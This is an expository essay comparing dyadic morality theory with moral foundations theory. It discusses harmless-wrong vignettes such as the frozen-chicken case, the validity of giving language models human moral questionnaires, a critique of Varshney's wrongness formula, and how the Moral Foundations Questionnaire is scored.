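# Harm-based and pluralist moral psychology as ways of measuring the morality of AI

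## Two accounts of what makes people call something wrong

Moral psychology is the study of how people judge acts and characters right or wrong. Researchers use surveys, interviews and experiments to learn what people condemn and why, and mostly leave philosophers to ask whether the condemnation is justified. One of the field's long-running disputes is whether condemnation comes from a single source in the mind or several.

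The psychologists Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and colleagues propose in their theory of dyadic morality (TDM) that people condemn an act to the extent that they see it as someone deliberately harming a victim who can suffer. Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues propose in moral foundations theory (MFT) that moral judgment comes from several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (a concern with degradation and the sacred). If MFT is right, someone can condemn a disloyal or degrading act without seeing a victim.

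The dispute was originally about people, and most of the evidence still concerns them. It matters for artificial intelligence because researchers have given language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, questionnaires and example sentences that psychologists wrote for people. If a model scores high on purity, the meaning of that score depends partly on whether purity is a separate part of human judgment.

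### Where the theories come from

Lawrence Kohlberg founded the modern field in the 1960s with the claim that moral development is the growth of a child's understanding of justice. He thought children advance by learning to take other people's perspectives. He treated respect for authority and loyalty to the group as a middle stage that people leave behind with enough practice. Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that an ethic of care develops alongside the ethic of justice and does not derive from it. Kohlberg eventually conceded the point.

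Elliot Turiel, writing a year after Gilligan, defined the moral domain as justice, rights and welfare, and separated it from social conventions such as school dress codes. He and his colleagues found that both children and adults tell moral violations from unconventional acts by whether a victim suffers. TDM comes from this tradition. Gray and Schein kept the idea that a victim distinguishes moral violations from other violations, and they adopted Turiel's observation that people with different beliefs about how the world works see harm in different acts.

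MFT grew out of anthropology. Richard Shweder did fieldwork in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar and concluded that developmental psychologists had been studying only the moral concerns that secular Western societies talk about most. He described three moral languages: an ethic of autonomy (harm, rights, justice), an ethic of community (duty, respect, loyalty) and an ethic of divinity (purity, sanctity, sin). Haidt, who had worked with Shweder, added evolutionary psychology and his own theory of social intuitionism, which holds that moral judgments come as quick feelings and that people mostly reason afterwards, to defend them. With Craig Joseph, he looked for concerns that recur in moral codes around the world and that evolutionary theorists could already explain. They compared morality to the sense of taste, in which five kinds of receptor support a huge variety of cuisines.

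*Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) presents this history as a steady rise in the number of recognised moral concerns, from Kohlberg's one to Gilligan's two to Shweder's three and onward, which suits its case. Shweder's own material is less one-sided. In one of his examples, the eldest son in a Brahmin family must eat a vegetarian diet after his father's funeral to clear the father's "death pollution", and it is a grave wrong if he eats chicken. A reader with MFT in mind sees a rule about purity and the sacred. Gray and Schein point out that believers expect the father's soul to suffer, so the act has a victim even though he is dead.

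The two traditions may also have been partly answering different questions. Landy (2016), in *Representations of moral violations*, reads Turiel's work as a theory of the features people attach to the idea of a moral violation, such as being wrong in every culture and harmful in itself. He reads MFT as a theory of how individuals differ in which acts they count as moral violations. Both theories could then be true. One person may count flag-burning as a moral violation and another may not, while each thinks of the acts they do count as harmful. Landy was writing about Turiel, but this is close to what Schein and Gray believe.

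### One source or several

Graham and colleagues define a monist as someone who thinks that all of morality rests on one basic value or sensitivity, and a pluralist as someone who thinks it rests on more than one. Their main example of a monist is Kohlberg, who based morality on justice. They name sensitivity to harm as the other common candidate for the single foundation and cite Gray's early work as an example. They object that monists keep their theories elegant by leaving out the cases that do not fit a single construct. They are not committed to exactly five foundations and expect their list to change, but they insist that there is more than one.

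In the full version of TDM that Schein and Gray set out in 2018, condemnation has three elements: the act breaks a norm, it provokes negative feeling, and it seems harmful. The vocabulary above has encouraged a simpler contrast, in which TDM treats morality as just harm while MFT makes room for everything else people care about, but this is wrong about the full version of TDM. An adult who spits in his own soup at a restaurant before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the next table, yet his act lacks the force of a moral wrong. Schein and Gray explain this by the absence of harm.

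Schein and Gray also accept that people hold a plurality of values, including loyalty, chastity and obedience, and that cultures differ over which of these they treat as moral matters. They argue that a value becomes a moral matter for someone when that person sees breaking it as harmful. They deny that each family of values has its own mental mechanism. They compare the foundations to genres of music, which are useful for sorting and describing but do not explain how anyone hears a tune.

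So the dispute is about mechanisms, and MFT's position on them has changed somewhat. In 2012 Haidt described mental modules as "little switches in the brains of all animals". A year later Graham and colleagues wrote that readers could accept MFT without accepting modules, provided they accept that evolution prepared the mind to learn values about several recurring social problems. Schein and Gray object that this weaker version is very hard to test. Their objection is reasonable, because few results would count against foundations that can overlap freely and need no separate mechanisms. But Graham and colleagues do list four claims, including pluralism, whose failure would refute the theory.

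Both camps think that moral judgment is mostly intuitive, that it has an innate basis which culture then shapes, and that harm is the most common moral concern. They disagree about acts that seem to hurt nobody but that people still condemn.

### The man and the frozen chicken

The Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFV) are one-sentence descriptions of violations that respondents rate for wrongness. One asks the respondent to imagine seeing a man have sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it for dinner. Its designers meant it to violate only purity. Psychologists call such a case a harmless wrong, meaning an act that researchers design to injure nobody but that many people still condemn. Haidt used a dead-chicken story in research as early as 1993, and others have changed the details to rule out possible harms. In the version in *Everything Is Permitted?*, a study of how people picture atheists,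 the man wears a condom and sterilises the carcass afterwards, so infection is no longer an easy objection.

In a test of the MFV, about thirty adults from an online panel rated the frozen-chicken sentence. Their average rating was 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 3 means "very wrong". A woman slapping another woman during an argument in a parking lot got 2.8. With so few raters the gap means little, but the chicken sentence clearly falls in the same range as minor violence. Respondents also picked the main reason why the act was wrong. Of them, 88% chose purity, none chose harm, and 6%, presumably two people, answered that it was not morally wrong.

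On its face, this favours MFT. According to MFT, the respondent pictures the scene, feels that something degrading has happened, and calls it wrong because of that feeling. If the respondent later mentions disease or psychological damage, those are justifications made up after the verdict.

On the TDM reading, the respondent immediately sees harm. The man may be harming his own mind or soul, anyone who shares the dinner, or someone he has not yet met. Schein and Gray remark that parents would not want such a man babysitting their daughter. A harm theorist also has an answer to the 88%. Respondents could choose only one reason, and they may have chosen the purity option because its phrase "degrading or disgusting acts" described the scene well, rather than because it captured what made the act seem wrong. That answer is fair, but it only makes the figure compatible with TDM. Supporting TDM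 would require asking respondents how much harm they saw.

*The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* offers a more mundane explanation. It argues that researchers' purity examples tend to be stranger and less severe than their harm examples, so apparent differences between purity and harm may be differences in strangeness and severity. The point about severity does not apply well to the MFV, where the harm items involve taunts and slaps rather than murder, and the purity items got the highest average wrongness ratings of any foundation. The point about strangeness is harder to dismiss in the chicken case.

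The same article notes that people who struggle to explain why the act is wrong find it easier to explain what is wrong with a man who would do it. *Everything Is Permitted?* has some evidence that readers form an impression of the man. Participants judged whether he was more likely to be a doctor or a doctor who also belonged to a particular group. The second option can never be more likely than the first. Yet when the group was people who do not believe in God, 57.6% chose it, compared with 3.2% to 20.5% for various ethnic groups. Each version had only 31 to 43 participants, but the difference is large. A rating of "very wrong" may therefore reflect a judgment of the person as well as the act.

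The two theories call for different measurements. An MFT researcher uses several items for each foundation, such as purity or care, and computes a separate score for each foundation. The chicken sentence is a good purity item if people's ratings of it correlate strongly with their ratings of other purity violations and less strongly with their ratings of the care items. A TDM researcher would use the same sentence but also ask how harmful the act seems, whom it seems to harm, and how strange and disgusting it is. The researcher would then test whether perceived harm predicts the wrongness ratings after controlling for strangeness and disgust. Many studies collect only wrongness ratings, which cannot distinguish between the two theories on their own.

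### What a score can mean, for people and for language models

In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the trait its makers claim it measures. The chicken sentence, for example, is presented as a measure of concern for purity. If respondents are in fact reacting to harm they perceive, or merely to oddity, the item still produces a score but has poor construct validity.

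Comparing groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same amount of the trait give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. In one MFV loyalty item, the US ambassador jokes in Great Britain about how stupid Americans are. *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* gave the vignettes to Polish respondents and changed him to the Polish ambassador in Germany. The item had to change, since a Pole owes no loyalty to the United States. But Poland's history with Germany is very different from America's with Britain, and the joke may well offend more. If Poles rated it worse than Americans rated the original, we couldn't tell without checking invariance whether they cared more about loyalty or had just been given a harsher item.

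A language model is a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible next fragment is. Its developers adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, until it predicts a vast body of writing well, and they usually train it further so that its output reads as a useful answer. To give it a questionnaire, a researcher types in the instructions, an item and the rating scale, and asks for a number. Because the program normally picks its words partly at random, the researcher may repeat the question many times and average the results. Some researchers instead record the probability the model gives each point on the scale.

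When a person rates the scenario of the man and his chicken a 3, the rating presumably follows some reaction to it, and TDM and MFT are theories about that reaction. A model can give the same rating, but it does so through a computation shaped by text that people wrote, possibly including text about this scenario. Something inside the model might still work like perceived harm or like a set of foundations, but that needs its own evidence, and so does the assumption that a test made for people measures the same thing in a model.

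### How people judge and what an AI should value

TDM and MFT are both descriptive theories: they explain how people judge, not what is right or good. Graham and colleagues stress that their project is "descriptive, not normative". The same is true of TDM, although the word "harm" makes this easy to forget. For example, John Harvey Kellogg condemned masturbation, citing a claim that it had done more damage to humanity than plague, war or smallpox. The harm he perceived explains his condemnation very well but doesn't justify it.

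The distinction also applies to AI. A developer who wants a model to predict how people will react to the chicken story needs a good description of human judgment. A developer deciding what the model itself should treat as wrong also needs an ethical argument. Even if TDM is true, it doesn't follow that an AI should treat only harmful acts as wrong, and even if MFT is true, it doesn't follow that an AI should score high on purity. A model that rates the man's dinner "not at all wrong" disagrees with most of the thirty or so people on the panel, but we can't tell from their ratings whether that is a defect.

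## How the harm account explains a moral judgment

According to TDM, a person who reads about the man and his frozen chicken compares the scene with a mental template of harm, in which an agent does damage to a patient (the theory's word for the victim). The theory is named after this pair, or dyad. The more closely an act matches the template, the more immoral it seems.

Gray's laboratory tested the template with a made-up verb. The sentence "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried" leaves the act unspecified, yet more than 80% of people judged acts like this immoral. Participants condemned John more when he gished Mary than when he simply gished, more when he did it intentionally than accidentally, and more when Mary cried than when she laughed. They had to answer quickly, which left little time to construct reasons. This is good evidence that signs of harm are enough to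 produce condemnation. It doesn't show whether people ever condemn an act without such signs, and harm can also be enough under MFT.

### What counts as harm

Schein and Gray use "harm" in a sense that is narrower than the everyday one because it requires an agent. If a town's water contains naturally occurring arsenic, the townspeople suffer, but nobody has harmed them in this sense. If the arsenic is there because of a mining company's misconduct, the company has harmed them. Their sense is also wider than the everyday one, because the patient (the one harmed) can be anything that people consider vulnerable, including an animal, a soul, a future generation or a country, and the damage can be spiritual as well as physical.

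Whether something fits a role depends on how much agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel) people attribute to it. People credit adults with both, puppies and small children mainly with experience, and God and Google mainly with agency. A chief executive hitting a two-year-old in the face therefore fits the template almost perfectly, while a one-year-old squashing an ant hardly fits it at all. The causal link also matters, so people condemn someone who poisons an allergic opponent by recommending a salad with peanuts more than someone who keeps quiet while the opponent orders it.

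All three elements come in degrees, so harm does too. Murder is at one end of the continuum and meditating alone is at the other, with prostitution, gossip and many political controversies in between. Schein and Gray therefore want researchers to ask how harmful an act seems, rather than whether it is harmful.

Proponents of the harm account think that people perceive harm intuitively, and they compare this perception to a fear of flying. A nervous passenger may accept that planes are safe and still feel in danger, and that feeling explains his fear better than accident statistics do. Similarly, participants may still have the impression that somebody suffers in a story after an experimenter assures them that nobody does.

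### From harm to wrongness and back

Schein and Gray call the step from harm to wrongness dyadic comparison, and they think it works like other kinds of categorisation. In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they compare it to deciding whether something is a bird. People classify a robin faster than an ostrich because a robin is a more typical bird.

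If moral judgment works this way, people should also be faster to classify very harmful acts as immoral. In one experiment, participants took about 600 milliseconds to classify murder and rape as harmful, about 800 for lying and prostitution, and about 850 for gossip and disrespect. Their times for classifying the same acts as immoral followed the same pattern, even after the researchers controlled for general negativity. Very harmful acts should also be the first immoral acts that come to mind. Schein and colleagues report in the magazine The Psychologist that when people were asked for the first immoral act they could think of, over 90% of the answers were acts such as murder, theft and adultery. This recall result is only weak evidence for the harm account over MFT, because MFT's proponents agree that harm is the most common moral concern.

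In the reverse step, dyadic completion, people who see an act or outcome as immoral tend to fill in the missing parts of the template. They may add a causal link, as when they hold a drug dealer who crashes while rushing home to hide cocaine more responsible for the crash than a driver with an innocent reason to hurry. They may add an agent, as when they blame God or a corporation for a disaster. Or they may add a patient, as when someone who disapproves of flag-burning comes to see it as having victims. Experiments on harmless wrongs mostly concern this last case.

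Comparison and completion reinforce each other. If an act seems slightly harmful, it will seem slightly wrong, which makes it seem more harmful, and so on. Schein and Gray call this the dyadic loop and use it to explain how a habit becomes a moral issue. Smoking was mostly a matter of preference until people began to worry about children breathing second-hand smoke. People in the ancient world sometimes celebrated masturbation because they thought it increased fertility and strength, but in the early 1700s an anonymous pamphlet called *Onania* warned of its "frightful consequences" and set off a moral panic. The loop also implies that an act enters the moral domain more easily than it leaves, since people who lose one reason for thinking it harmful will tend to find another.

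The loop makes the theory harder to test. If perceived harm and perceived wrongness increase each other, finding them together doesn't tell us which came first. Someone who favours MFT can still say that people see victims in flag-burning only after judging it wrong. Schein and Gray answer that the two perceptions adjust to each other in parallel, not in separate steps. They may well be right, but then correlations won't do much to settle the dispute. Researchers have to change one perception and measure the effect on the other, as they did with gishing.

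Gray and the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that people tend to typecast others as either moral agents or moral patients, and that the more someone seems like one, the less he seems like the other. People therefore think of heroes and villains, who are both agents, as relatively insensitive to pain, and they blame victims less for doing wrong because victims are patients. Typecasting also means that people can agree that damage occurred and still disagree about who the victim is. At the height of the AIDS epidemic, sympathy for HIV-positive men depended on whether the observer saw a helpless sick man or someone responsible for his own misfortune.

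### How loyalty, authority and purity become harm

Schein and Gray describe values such as loyalty, authority and purity as "transformations" or "intermediaries" of harm.

In a transformation, the template stays the same but less obvious things fill its roles. Someone who condemns an impure act may think it damages the body, the future self or the soul. Someone who condemns disloyalty may see the country as the patient, and will see more damage if the country risks being destroyed in war. Someone who condemns disobedience may see the social order as the patient.

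An intermediary is a value that people treat as something that can itself be harmed. One of Shweder's Indian informants objected to a widow eating "hot" food because it would affect her dead husband's spirit, which is a direct harm. The informant also saw a harm through an intermediary, since the widow would "lose her sanctity" and then suffer from the loss. Anita Bryant, who campaigned against gay rights in the United States in the 1970s, saw a longer chain of harms. She thought gay rights would persuade children to be gay, which would destroy their souls, undermine the American family, bankrupt the nation and eventually lead to anarchy. When Schein and Gray proposed the idea of intermediaries in 2018, they conceded that nobody had tested it.

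Schein and Gray also use harm to explain why people don't treat all their values as moral. Being late for a job interview is foolish but not immoral, while being late for your daughter's wedding may be immoral because it hurts her. Similarly, a liberal professor may want her graduate students to respect her authority without thinking that disrespect is much of a moral wrong.

Two people with the same template can therefore disagree about a great deal. In their post for SPSP, Schein and Gray ask readers to imagine being unable to marry the person they love, and then burning forever in a pit of fire. A secular supporter of gay marriage thinks banning it causes the first harm, while an opponent who believes in hell thinks allowing it leads to the second. Both condemn harm to a patient, but they disagree about whether hell exists and who goes there. According to Econlib's review of Gray's book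 *Outraged*, he similarly holds that people disagree over how severe a harm is and whether someone's claim to be a victim is valid.

Abortion is a harder case. Schein and Gray say that both sides accept killing bacteria and condemn killing babies, so the two sides disagree about whether a ten-week-old fetus is more like bacteria or a baby. *Morals and harm* (2016), a reader's letter in The Psychologist, objects that people mostly disagree about abortion over principles, including a woman's rights, and that such disputes don't reduce to harm. The letter has a point, because someone can believe that a fetus feels pain and still think the woman is entitled to decide. A harm theorist could reply that forcing her to continue the pregnancy harms her. But if violating a right always counts as harm, it is unclear what the theory rules out.

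### A formula for wrongness

Researchers who want to use TDM in AI have to state it more exactly. In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, Aliman and Kester (2019) argued that if people judge agents, acts and patients together, an AI system that scores only outcomes will miss much of what people care about. They proposed a score Uₓ(s, a, s′), where x is the person judging, s the situation before the act, a the act and s′ the situation afterwards. They did not specify how x derives the score from these.

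Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, offers a way to calculate one. Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, gives the formula:

W = k(A × P × H)^α

- W is how wrong the act seems to a particular observer.
- A is how intentional the agent seems.
- P is how vulnerable the patient seems.
- H is the strength of the link between them. Varshney describes it in one place as the magnitude of the harm and elsewhere as its causality.
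- k is a weight for the kind of act, above 1 for breaking a sacred taboo and below 1 for something run-of-the-mill.
- α is an exponent for a culture's sensitivity to wrongdoing.

H on its own is not what Schein and Gray mean by perceived harm. The whole product A × P × H comes closer.

Suppose two people hear about a woman who burned her country's flag in private. The values in this example are invented, with k and α set to 1. Both observers think she acted deliberately, so A is 0.9. One of them hardly thinks of a country as something that can suffer (P = 0.1) and sees little damage (H = 0.2), which gives 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.018. The other sees the country as vulnerable (P = 0.8) and the damage as real (H = 0.6), which gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432. The second observer finds the act 24 times as wrong, although the same formula applies to both.

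The formula multiplies its terms, so W is zero if any of them is zero. In Varshney's example, people don't think it wrong to damage a rock, because rocks can't feel. Likewise, if a reader of the frozen-chicken sentence sees no patient, P is zero and so is W, however deliberately the man acted and however sacred the taboo. The formula can match the panel's average of "very wrong" only if completion supplies a patient, so the harm account relies entirely on completion to explain harmless wrongs. For example, if the reader decides that the man has damaged his own soul, with P at 0.5 and H at 0.4, W rises to 0.18.

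For Schein and Gray, completion usually starts from an act that already seems somewhat wrong, but the formula assigns no wrongness to an act without a patient. Something else, perhaps disgust or the sense that the man has broken a norm, must prompt the reader to look for a victim. A critic can then ask why the disgust couldn't have produced the condemnation directly. Varshney says that every moral computation must end with a complete pair, but this doesn't explain why people treat the man's dinner as a moral matter.

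The exponent has a smaller problem. Varshney says an α above 1 represents vigilance, in which even minor events cause great outrage. But raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power above 1 makes it smaller. With α at 2, the flag-burning scores fall from 0.018 to about 0.0003 and from 0.432 to about 0.19. Varshney's description works if observers rate each element from 1 to 7, but then P can never be zero, so the formula would count damaging a rock as slightly wrong.

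### Varshney's adjustments and the failed murder

Varshney adds several rules, which he calls operators or mechanisms, that adjust the values before multiplication. One is completion, and in another, observers infer the agent's intention from the outcome. The evidence for this second rule is the Knobe effect. In the standard example, a chief executive starts a programme for profit and says he doesn't care about the environment. People say he acted intentionally if the programme damages the environment but not if it helps, although his attitude is the same in both cases. Varshney writes this as A_inferred = g(valence(S), A), where S is the outcome for the patient, valence is whether that outcome is good or bad, and g is an unspecified function. Observers then check the inference by asking whether the damage would have happened without the agent's intention. If it would, they treat the event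 as a tragedy.

The typecasting rule is A ∝ 1/P, meaning that perceived intention falls as perceived vulnerability rises. This makes sense when A and P describe the same person. For example, a villain may seem less intentional when we learn about his heartbreaking childhood. In the wrongness formula, however, A is the agent's intention and P is the victim's vulnerability. If we apply the rule there literally, A × P becomes a constant, and neither affects W. The rule needs separate symbols for each person's intention and vulnerability.

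Other rules fit cases with more than two people into the two roles of agent and victim. Observers merge a firing squad into one agent and divide its agency equally among the members. They merge victims in the same way, which Varshney uses to explain why people care more about one named victim than about thousands of anonymous ones. When one person tells another to hurt a third, observers process two pairs in sequence and add the wrongness of each, though they often treat the go-between as a tool. Varshney also sets P at effectively zero for a corporation, because it can't feel pain. That may explain why corporate fraud feels less wrong than assault, but the same reasoning would set P at zero for a country, and TDM's account of loyalty depends on people seeing countries as vulnerable.

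Varshney says that people judge a failed murder more severely than an accidental killing because the intention behind the failed murder is high. We can check the formula against this claim using more invented values, again with k and α set to 1.

| Case | A | P | H | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed murder, victim grazed | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.072 |
| Failed murder, clean miss | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
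| Accidental killing, no intention | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Accidental killing, some intention inferred | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.08 |

The formula makes the attempted murder worse than the accidental killing, as Varshney does, if the accident involves no intention and the attempt does some damage. If the attempt does no damage, both cases score zero. If observers infer even a little intention from the death, as the Knobe effect suggests they might, the accident scores worse than a shot that only grazes its victim. Changing α doesn't alter the ranking, because it affects both cases alike. Varshney's remark requires intention to count for more than damage, but the formula gives them equal weight.

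A harm theorist could give the missed shot a high H because the victim might have died. Schein and Gray count potential harm, which is how they explain why people condemn drunk drivers who get home safely. But H would then stand for potential harm in one case and actual harm in the other.

None of this counts against TDM itself, since a better formula might fit the theory, but even a perfect formula wouldn't count in its favour. Varshney says he is putting an existing theory into mathematics and presents no evidence that it describes people correctly. He suggests getting the formula's values by asking language models to rate agents, patients and acts.

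### Whether perceived harm can explain anything

Haidt, Graham and the psychologist Peter Ditto answered Schein and Gray on the SPSP blog by comparing TDM to Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran differently during emissions tests. Gray and his colleagues introduce the theory by claiming that people understand all morality through harm, but according to the critics, their experiments test only whether harm is "central", meaning more important, frequent or accessible than other concerns. The definition of harm also expands to include any personal, group, institutional or spiritual offence. If impurity is harm to the soul and disrespect is harm to authority, it's difficult to think of an immoral act that would be evidence against the theory.

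The critics accept dyadic completion, so they agree that people see victims in unlikely places. They object that TDM replaces one question with another. If conservatives condemn flag-burning more because they see more harm in it, we still need to know why they see more harm. Schein and Gray offer some answers, such as religious belief, disease and war, but these mostly explain moral attitudes we already know about. The theory does little to predict what a particular group will see as harmful next.

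Schein and Gray present the flexibility of their account as a strength. They imagine five kinds of agent, twenty kinds of act and fifteen kinds of patient, which would give 1,500 varieties of moral judgment from one template. Critics worry that this flexibility makes it possible to find harm after the fact. Adultery, for example, counted as a harmful act in the study of what comes to mind first, but Gray has used it elsewhere as an everyday example of impurity.

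The psychologist Audun Dahl argued that TDM's defenders need to separate two claims. One defines immoral acts as those that result from perceived harm, which makes the theory true by definition. The other is that acts already defined as immoral always result from perceived harm, which requires an independent definition of "immoral". Giner-Sorolla, Myers and Rottman (2023), in *Moral Content is Varied, And Premature Definitions Should Not Constrain It*, reply that TDM's defenders instead test whether people always perceive harm when they decide that an act is immoral. Researchers can test this without defining morality, since participants make both judgments.

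The best reply to the Volkswagen charge is that participants decide whether they see a victim, so it doesn't matter how many victims a psychologist can think of. Schein and Gray also make falsifiable predictions. Participants' own ratings of harm should predict their condemnation better than researchers' views of what is harmless, and ratings of harm and wrongness should correlate more strongly when people have to answer fast.

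The reply works only if researchers accept what participants tell them. Schein and Gray discuss a study in which Chinese participants rated refusing to give up a bus seat to an elderly person as more immoral than murdering that person. They suggest that the researchers may have measured politeness instead of morality. That's plausible, given how odd the result is. But if TDM must explain whatever people call "immoral", its defenders can't set aside answers because they are inconvenient.

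Schein and Gray say that TDM would be false if, after controlling for norms and negative feeling, intuitive perceptions of harm had no causal link to intuitive judgments of immorality. This test is too easy to pass, since harm also causes some condemnation according to MFT. Their claim that exceptions are rare and unstable, and take effort to maintain, is stronger. It would be doubtful if many people, answering quickly, called an act morally wrong, reported no damage to anyone's body, soul, family or society, and kept that judgment later.

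An experiment could test the theory more strictly by making an act seem more degrading but not more harmful. Under TDM, disgust can strengthen the condemnation of an act that already seems harmful, so the researchers would have to start with acts that people see as almost harmless. If those acts came to seem seriously immoral while perceived harm stayed near zero, TDM would be wrong about what makes them seem immoral.

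## How moral foundations are defined and turned into questionnaires

TDM's critics complain that almost anything can count as harm. MFT has a similar problem with foundations, since people care about a great many things and a theory that gave each of them its own foundation would explain very little. In 2013 the theory's authors set five conditions for a foundation, and Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, still use them:

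- People commonly apply the concern when they judge others, even if they aren't involved themselves.
- Violations provoke quick, automatic feelings.
- The concern appears in many cultures, though not necessarily in all.
- There is evidence that people are born prepared to learn it.
- Evolutionary theorists already have a good model of how it could have evolved.

Loyalty seems to do well on this list. People immediately despise traitors, even in wars that never affected them, and a group whose members stuck together could plausibly have beaten its rivals. But people might despise traitors because they see them as harming the group, and the first three conditions don't rule this out. Only the last two could show that loyalty has a separate origin, and they are the hardest to test. The lecture notes *Moral Foundations Theory Reprise* quote all five conditions, but the lecturer is still "unsure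 what exactly a moral foundation is".

### The list of foundations

In 2004 Haidt and Joseph began with four concerns: suffering, reciprocity, hierarchy and purity. They and their colleagues later divided hierarchy into loyalty and authority, which gave the five foundations used in most of the research. Haidt then proposed a sixth, liberty, to cover resentment of domination and coercion. He did so partly because economic conservatives complained that the fairness foundation left out their view that people should get what they have earned.

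Atari and colleagues treat liberty as a candidate foundation that researchers haven't agreed on, along with honour, honesty, ownership and efficiency. They replaced fairness with two foundations, equality and proportionality. Suppose two friends earn $300 for painting a fence, and one of them did two thirds of the work. Equality favours $150 each, while proportionality favours $200 and $100. Someone can care about both, since they are not opposite ends of one scale. Across 19 countries, the correlation between them averaged 0.21, ranging from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

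The table gives slightly shortened versions of the six current definitions, each with an item from the MFQ-2, the 2023 revision of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ).

| Foundation | Intuitions about | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding emotional and physical damage to another individual | "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard." |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income." |
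| Proportionality | Rewards that match merit or contribution | "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money." |
| Loyalty | Cooperating with one's own group and competing with others | "Everyone should defend their country, if called upon." |
| Authority | Deferring to legitimate authorities and defending traditions, which provide stability and fend off chaos | "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue." |
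| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination and degradation | "I believe chastity is an important virtue." |

Care in MFT is much narrower than perceived harm in TDM, because it covers only damage to another individual. If a man thinks that pornography is corrupting his soul, TDM counts this as harm and MFT counts it as purity. MFT's definition of authority includes the belief that authorities fend off chaos, which is very close to the harm that Schein and Gray think people see in disobedience. So the theories disagree partly about how to classify the same belief.

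The list may well change again, as MFT's creators expect. A rival group led by Oliver Curry has already proposed seven moral domains, which include bravery and property but not purity.

### Two groups of foundations and the political finding

In MFT, care and fairness are the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, because they hold groups together. In 2009 Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek used this grouping to describe American politics. They reported that liberals rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives give weight to all five foundations. Zakharin and Bates later reused answers from 7,130 people in one of the 2009 studies for *Remapping the foundations of morality* (2021).

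A scoring sheet by Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008), *Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, gives a rough idea of the effect. The average politically moderate American scored 20.2 out of 30 on care, 20.5 on fairness, 16.0 on loyalty, 16.5 on authority and 12.6 on purity. Liberals scored a bit higher than this on care and fairness and much lower on the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity), and conservatives showed the opposite pattern.

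The pattern has held up fairly well in questionnaires. Atari and colleagues asked 3,902 people in 19 countries to place themselves on a ten-point scale from left to right. With the other foundations held constant, each extra point on the five-point authority scale went with a position 0.55 points further right, and each extra point on equality went with a position 0.57 points further left. For purity, the difference was only 0.13 points to the right, probably because people who score high on it also tend to score high on authority and loyalty. Higher proportionality scores also went with positions further right, though *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* describes proportionality as a concern that bridges left and right.

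Other evidence is weaker. The 2009 article also counted moral words in sermons and found that conservative clergy used more authority and purity words. A much larger replication confirmed only 30% of the original results, with effects about 38 times smaller. Zakharin and Bates cite a meta-analysis in which the correlations between foundations and politics were close to zero in Black samples. They also cite studies suggesting that people's politics shape their MFQ answers rather than the other way round. In one, the researcher added partisan cues to the items, and people's agreement shifted accordingly. If that is generally true, the foundations describe how liberals and conservatives talk about morality but don't explain how they came to their politics.

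### What a score on the MFQ means

The MFQ has 30 scored items in two halves, each with three items per foundation. In the relevance half, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 ("not at all relevant") to 5 ("extremely relevant"). One care item is "Whether or not someone was cruel". In the judgment half, respondents rate how strongly they agree or disagree with a statement, again from 0 to 5. One purity item is "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed". Two extra items are included to catch careless respondents. In one of them, respondents rate whether being good at maths is morally relevant.

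To get a purity score, researchers either add up the six purity answers for a total between 0 and 30 or average them for a score between 0 and 5. They need to report which they did, because an average of 4 equals a total of 24, nearly twice the typical score of moderate Americans, whereas a total of 4 would mean that the person hardly cares about purity. *Future of nature, our future*, which used data from Poland and Sweden, numbered the same answers from 1 to 6 instead of 0 to 5, so an average of 4 on the original scale would be a 5 there.

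Suppose a woman averages 4 on the purity scale, meaning that she typically calls purity considerations "very relevant" and moderately agrees with statements in favour of purity. We can reasonably conclude that she endorses purity more than most Americans do, but we can't tell from the average which items produced it. The original scale included the item "Whether or not someone acted in a way that God would approve of", so she may have scored high partly because she is religious. A devout person could also rate that item highly while thinking that God mostly disapproves of cruelty.

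We also don't know how harshly she would judge a particular impure act. The 2009 article itself described relevance ratings as "self-theories about moral judgment", meaning people's beliefs about how they judge. The judgment items were meant to be more concrete, but *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* argues that they are also general statements. The title of *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior*, which used the MFQ in two of its three studies, is another reason not to use the score to predict what she would do.

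Most importantly for the dispute with TDM, we don't know why she cares about purity. She may find impure acts wrong in themselves, or she may think they damage people's bodies and souls. The item about disgusting things comes closest to separating these possibilities because it specifies that nobody is harmed. If she agrees with it, she at least accepts the principle that harmless acts can be wrong. But she may have taken "harmed" to mean physically injured by someone else, and people who accept an abstract principle don't always apply it to particular cases.

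### How the vignettes work

The Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFV) present concrete acts for people to judge, in items similar enough to use in brain scanners. Each vignette has 14 to 17 words and begins with "You see", so that the respondent imagines witnessing the act. Each is meant to violate a single foundation. Care violations involve strangers, because hurting a friend would also be disloyal. Loyalty violations happen in public, in front of a competing group, and the offender represents his own side. Purity violations all include something physically disgusting, and they exclude desecrated flags and churches because people may hold these sacred for other reasons. The MFV also include vignettes for liberty, such as a man forcing his wife to change her religion.

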